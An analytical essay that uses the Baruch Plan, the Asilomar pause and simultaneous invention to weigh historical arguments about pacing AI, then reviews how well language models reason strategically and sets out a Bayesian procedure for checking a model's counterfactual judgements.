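Nobody has managed anything quite like advanced AI before, so people who plan for it often argue from older technologies. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison with nuclear weapons seems to have prevailed over others. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and a few months later the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who want international rules for AI instead use the treaty and the agency that limit the spread of nuclear weapons as models.

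Historical analogies about AI strategy usually contain a counterfactual. Someone who wants a Manhattan Project for AI because the first one succeeded is assuming that the United States would have been worse off without it. Historical arguments for international control, for a pause and against any slowdown also depend on what would have happened if people had acted differently.

### Could the Baruch Plan have worked?

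In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to a United Nations commission that an international body control atomic energy. The Soviet Union made a rival proposal within days, and the talks had failed by the end of the year. If better diplomacy could have prevented the nuclear arms race, similar diplomacy might prevent one over AI.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. The Soviet Union would have had to open its uranium resources to a survey first, while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium, and that the plan asked them to show both before the Americans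 decided whether to keep playing. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a threat to the Soviets. Stalin also wanted his own bomb, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs.

Zaidi and Dafoe therefore think that clearer policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. They list what might have:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior position in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945.
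- The two countries have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They are equally strong, in both nuclear and conventional forces.
- Their leaders worry far more about the long-term danger of an arms race.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme by force or threats.

Zaidi and Dafoe call these "distant counterfactuals", but Stalin's death in his mid-sixties would have been no bigger a change to history than the archduke's survival. It is more doubtful whether Stalin's successors would have accepted international control. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the period is a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They advise studying how the people involved formed their beliefs, instead of treating the failure itself as the main evidence.

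Others have drawn two different lessons from that failed negotiation, which is consistent with both. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI takes it to show that states resist giving up sovereignty, so AI agreements should make giving it up easier. *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly, though its author is unsure which lessons matter most.

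Even if we were certain of an answer about 1946, it might not apply to AI. States controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies develop most AI. Nuclear tests are also easier to detect than AI training, and by 1946 Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger of nuclear weapons. These differences make agreement less likely now, but others make it more likely. For example, today's great powers know much more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did.

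### Did the Asilomar pause change anything?

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared the experiments could create dangerous microbes, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California ended the moratorium and recommended safety rules. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* is one of many articles that look to Asilomar for lessons about AI. In Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), the historian Luis Campos calls Asilomar a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all kinds of ways.

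Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study written to help people judge early work on AI risk, that every scientist complied with the moratorium. This shows that researchers can stop promising work for seven months. Whether stopping made a difference depends on the outcome in question.

The pause probably did not prevent a disaster. The authorities relaxed the rules on this research as evidence accumulated, and by 2015 few limits remained. But nobody knew this in 1974, so the pause may still have been a sensible decision. Grace asks separately whether the scientists' predictions were correct and whether they were reasonable at the time.

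The pause may have made laboratories safer, and Berg considered this one of Asilomar's most important effects. But Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes a conference in January 1973 where scientists had already discussed dangerous habits such as sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, so some of the improvement might have come without the pause.

The effect on regulation is the hardest to judge. The organisers wanted to show that scientists could regulate themselves, but the publicity set off a national argument, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. If the scientists had kept quiet, there might have been no bills, or stricter ones after a newspaper discovered the experiments. Berg called the question hypothetical and declined to answer when a television interviewer asked him in 1977 whether he regretted speaking out.

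### Do technologies arrive on time?

Pauses and crash programmes matter less if a technology would have arrived at about the same time anyway. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order whatever anyone decides. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

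Barnett and colleagues' best evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues also point to failed bans, such as Britain's attempt to stop exports of industrial machinery and American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s.

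If Bell had never lived, people would probably have had telephones almost as soon, just as the dictator in the case of the two assassins would have died even without the first shot. But lists of inventions leave out technologies that people could have built and did not, so they cannot show how common such technologies are. Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like one, and reply that one generation is too short a time to tell.

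In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that regulation changes what is profitable and therefore what companies build.

Barnett and colleagues concede that bans can delay a technology. They estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Two years is trivial over a century, but it is about as much time as people who want to slow AI down hope to gain. A slowdown could therefore be worthwhile even if technologies arrive roughly on time by the standards of Barnett and colleagues.

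### What the case for pacing AI assumes

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 he called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, mainly because AI was doing more and more of the work of building new models (Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026)). At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined the laws he wants, including outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help develop future ones.

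His case relies on several judgements that are at least partly historical:

- A pause in 2023 would have achieved little.
- AI is safer than it would have been if Anthropic had never existed.
- Bank supervision, in which some regulators work alongside a bank's own staff, is a good precedent for evaluators inside AI companies.
- If democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones would build powerful AI first.
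- The United States is far enough ahead of China to slow down somewhat.
- One or two extra years of safety research would greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei dismisses the idea of a 2023 pause because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is plausible for research, but he also counts time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down now, and a pause in 2023 would have given people some of that time too.

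The claim about Anthropic is harder to assess. Amodei reports that job candidates often chose the company for some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice once candidates told them so. He also accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate and so don't justify the extra speed. A defender of the company could argue that rivals would have built equally powerful models just as soon without it, but would then need to explain why those rivals wouldn't also have adopted the same safety practices.

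In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) writes that no company or country can risk stopping first. Asilomar is a partial counterexample, because scientists stopped before any law required it. But the pause was short, and the scientists were not competing for a market worth trillions of dollars.

The dispute over China matters most to the decision. Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The forecaster Eli Lifland disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

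Officials have badly misjudged such a lead before. After 1945 many in Washington expected the United States to have the only atomic bombs for years. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested a bomb the following year.

In Lifland's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it continued. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. All these delays are well short of the year or two that Amodei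 hopes for, although his proposal would let a government agency lengthen the wait.

Amodei's case for slowing down now does not depend on his judgement about 2023, but the policy could fail if he is wrong about the American lead. A planner with time to investigate only one of these judgements should choose the one about the lead, even though that question is mostly about the present and history can only help to answer it.

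### Language models as strategists

A planner might ask a model to weigh all this. In the venture tournament, Gemini ranked new businesses better than people did, but the tournament did not test whether it could run one. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a business-school exercise in which the player manages an invented battery company for eight simulated years.

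The company gets about 80% of its revenue from an established battery and the rest from a new technology, the supercapacitor. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget between the two. Research on supercapacitors takes several years to bring a return. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the established battery.

Four of six models could already explain how to win the exercise, so Allen and McDonald renamed the company and its products and rewrote the introduction. When they asked the same models about the renamed version, none gave useful advice.

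A run's score is the average of three results, each scaled so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1:

score = (total profit + total revenue + final-year revenue from the new technology) ÷ 3

Models improved until early 2025, when o3-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the average of 249 MBA students. Later and generally stronger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below the students. GPT-5 made good profits but neglected supercapacitors. In one run, its output gave the long wait and the poor fit with current demand as reasons for pausing all research on them.

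Allen and McDonald see this as a weakness in planning for an uncertain future, but the scoring may exaggerate it because they did not tell the models what to aim for. For example, a player who scores 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new technology averages 0.43 and loses to a player who scores 0.6 for each. If profit counted for 70% of the score and the other two for 15% each, the first player would win by 0.69 to 0.60. The students also had an advantage, since they were taking a course on how established companies lose to new technologies.

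However, a different goal does not fully explain the results. When Allen and McDonald told the models to emphasise the new technology, GPT-5 improved only slightly and still did worse than the best smaller models had done without that instruction. With the instruction, those smaller models overspent on supercapacitors and did much worse. A sentence about priorities could change a model's advice on AI strategy just as much. The study includes no models from 2026, so it is unclear whether the best current ones still underinvest.

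The exercise's great advantage over history is that anyone can replay a year with a different decision and see what changes. But the results follow from rules that its designers wrote to teach a lesson about new technologies. A model that plays well has either worked out those rules or reasons about business as the designers do, and neither would show that it can reason well about rivalry between the United States and China.

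The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*. The issue's introductory essay, *Can AI Do Strategy?*, divides strategic thinking into four levels, extending a scheme by Judea Pearl:

1. Predict what will happen if things continue as they are.
2. Estimate the effect of a familiar action.
3. Work out what would follow from an action that the organisation has never tried.
4. Invent a new way of seeing the problem that makes new actions possible.

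Reasoning from the Baruch Plan to an AI treaty belongs to the essay's third level, where AI would find analogies and explore counterfactuals, and people would judge whether an analogy is relevant and whether its lesson applies. This division makes sense if people are better than AI at judging relevance, but there is little evidence that they are. In EconCausal, most models had trouble applying a finding to a new setting, and so did the three economists who took the test.

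The essay also predicts that organisations will first hand over decisions where they can measure performance, not where the reasoning is deepest. A company can compare a model's sales forecast with its actual sales, but it has no way to check a claim about what would have happened if events in 1946 had gone differently. On this view, historical counterfactuals should be among the last judgements that anyone delegates.

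### How advice changes the person who receives it

Most planners would use a model as an adviser and make the decision themselves. Allen and McDonald describe a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants who used it produced work that was more than 40% higher in quality and finished over 25% faster.

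Dell'Acqua and colleagues also included a business case that GPT-4 handled badly, in which consultants had to combine messy information about one company. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to recommend the right course. They still finished faster, and assessors rated the quality of their written recommendations higher.

GPT-4 is now very old, and a current model might well solve that case. But the experiment shows that a model's advice can make a report more persuasive while making its conclusion less accurate. Unlike a consultant's client, who may eventually discover the mistake, someone who reads a well-written account of what a pause in 2023 would have achieved never will, because there was no pause to compare it with.

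### What a weak opinion is worth

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50% chance that some claim about history is true, and asks a model. Suppose also that the model says "yes" to 70% of true claims of this kind and to 40% of false ones. After a "yes", the probability that the claim is true is

(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.64

If a model said "yes" to 70% of true claims about historical counterfactuals and 70% of false ones, its answer would not help anyone judge whether a claim is true. These rates are invented, because nobody can check what would have happened.

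Ten answers from one model come from the same weights and the same training text, so if the model has learned a mistaken view of the Cold War, it will probably repeat the mistake. Ten "yes" answers from it are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Each independent "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75, and 1.75¹⁰ is about 269, so ten of them would raise the probability from 50% to 99.6%.

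To see how much this matters, suppose that on some share of questions the model has a fixed opinion and gives it all ten times, while on the rest its ten answers are independent. The fixed opinions are right as often as single answers are. This is the planner's belief after ten answers of "yes":

| Share of questions with a fixed opinion | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.6% |
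| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 100% | 64% |

A small share has a large effect because ten independent answers rarely all agree. Even when the claim is true, the chance of ten "yes" answers is only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so unanimous answers often reflect a fixed opinion. Using models from several companies should help somewhat, but those models are trained on many of the same books.

Whether 64% accuracy is useful depends on the decision. Suppose a government values a treaty at 100 if the other side would keep it and at nothing otherwise, and negotiating costs 30. The government should negotiate if the chance that the other side would keep the treaty is above 30%. If it puts that chance at 50% before asking the model, a "no" would lower it only to 33%, so the government should negotiate whatever the model answers.

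If negotiating costs 60, the government should not go ahead at 50% but should at 64%. The model would say "yes" 55% of the time, and the expected gain from asking is

0.55 × (0.636 × 100 − 60) ≈ 2

The advice is worth about 2% of the value of a successful treaty. That could still be a lot of money, but only if the assumed rates are right. If the model answers "yes" to 60% of false claims instead of 40%, a "yes" raises the probability to only 54%, and a government that trusted the original rates would negotiate when it should not.

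### Whether to use the model's verdict at all

One cautious policy is to use models to suggest mechanisms, sources and objections, but to ignore their conclusions about what would have happened. A planner can look up a source and test an objection, so a bad suggestion wastes only time. Nobody can check the conclusion in the same way, and the consultants' experience suggests that people may trust it because it is well written.

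The opposing argument is that somebody has to make the judgement, and human experts also have a poor record. Groves knew more about building atomic bombs than almost anyone and still underestimated the Soviet programme. Tetlock and Lebow's experts gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Teams of the best AI systems now forecast about as well as teams of professionals, so it would be odd to rule out a model's opinion on principle while accepting a historian's.

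This argument is right that human judgement deserves no automatic preference. But a model's opinion about the Baruch Plan is partly a summary of what historians have written about it. A planner who has read Zaidi and Dafoe learns very little from hearing a similar view from a model, because the model may have got it from their paper. The model's opinion is most useful when it differs from the planner's, since the planner can then ask for the reason and check it.

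Planners can reasonably ask a language model for its verdict on a historical counterfactual, but they should give it little weight. They should act on it by changing strategy only after finding evidence that would justify the change regardless of who pointed it out.

### A procedure for checking an answer

The evidence on reasoning, bias and forecasting suggests the following steps, illustrated with the example of Stalin's death. Steps marked untested rest on argument alone.

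1. Before asking, write down an estimate and the probability at which the decision would change, and do not tell the model either, since GPT-4.1 tended to favour the user's side. Writing the estimate down first is untested.
2. State the premise, how it comes about, the outcome and a date. For example: "If Stalin had died of a heart attack in October 1945, would the United States and the Soviet Union have signed a treaty by the end of 1947 that put all their atomic plants under international control?" Historians disagree less when the question has a date, but the effect on models is untested.
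3. Ask what really happened, then give the premise in a second message. A similar method helped with logic puzzles but is untested on history.
4. Ask for the causal links as a list and check each one against sources. Listing the links helped 2024 models with stories about what did happen. In this case, one link would be that Stalin's likely successors cared less about having a bomb, and a historian could look for evidence in what they wrote and did.
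5. Ask about the new case before mentioning any precedent, because misleading precedents lowered accuracy in EconCausal. That test covered economic findings, not diplomacy.
6. Repeat the question in new conversations, with the opposite wording and under different theories of international relations. The choice of theory affected forecasts about invented nations, but the effect on historical counterfactuals is untested.
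7. Apply the principle behind the answer to cases with known results. If the argument is that new leaders make concessions, the planner should look at what happened after other dictators died, including cases where policy did not change. Obscure cases are better because the model is less likely to remember them. This step is untested.
8. Count all the answers from one model as roughly one opinion, then compare the result with the estimate from the first step. The arithmetic supports this, but nobody knows how strongly models' errors overlap on historical questions.

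All eight steps could take a day or more, so the procedure is worth using only when the answer could change an important decision. If the fourth step turns up no source for a crucial link, the reader can stop there and treat the claim as speculation.

Researchers could test the whole procedure by giving analysts policy questions from randomised trials whose results are not yet public. They could randomly assign each analyst to work alone, with a model, or with a model and these steps. Each analyst would give a probability and a level of confidence before and after the advice. When the results came out, the researchers could see whether the steps had made people more accurate or only more confident.
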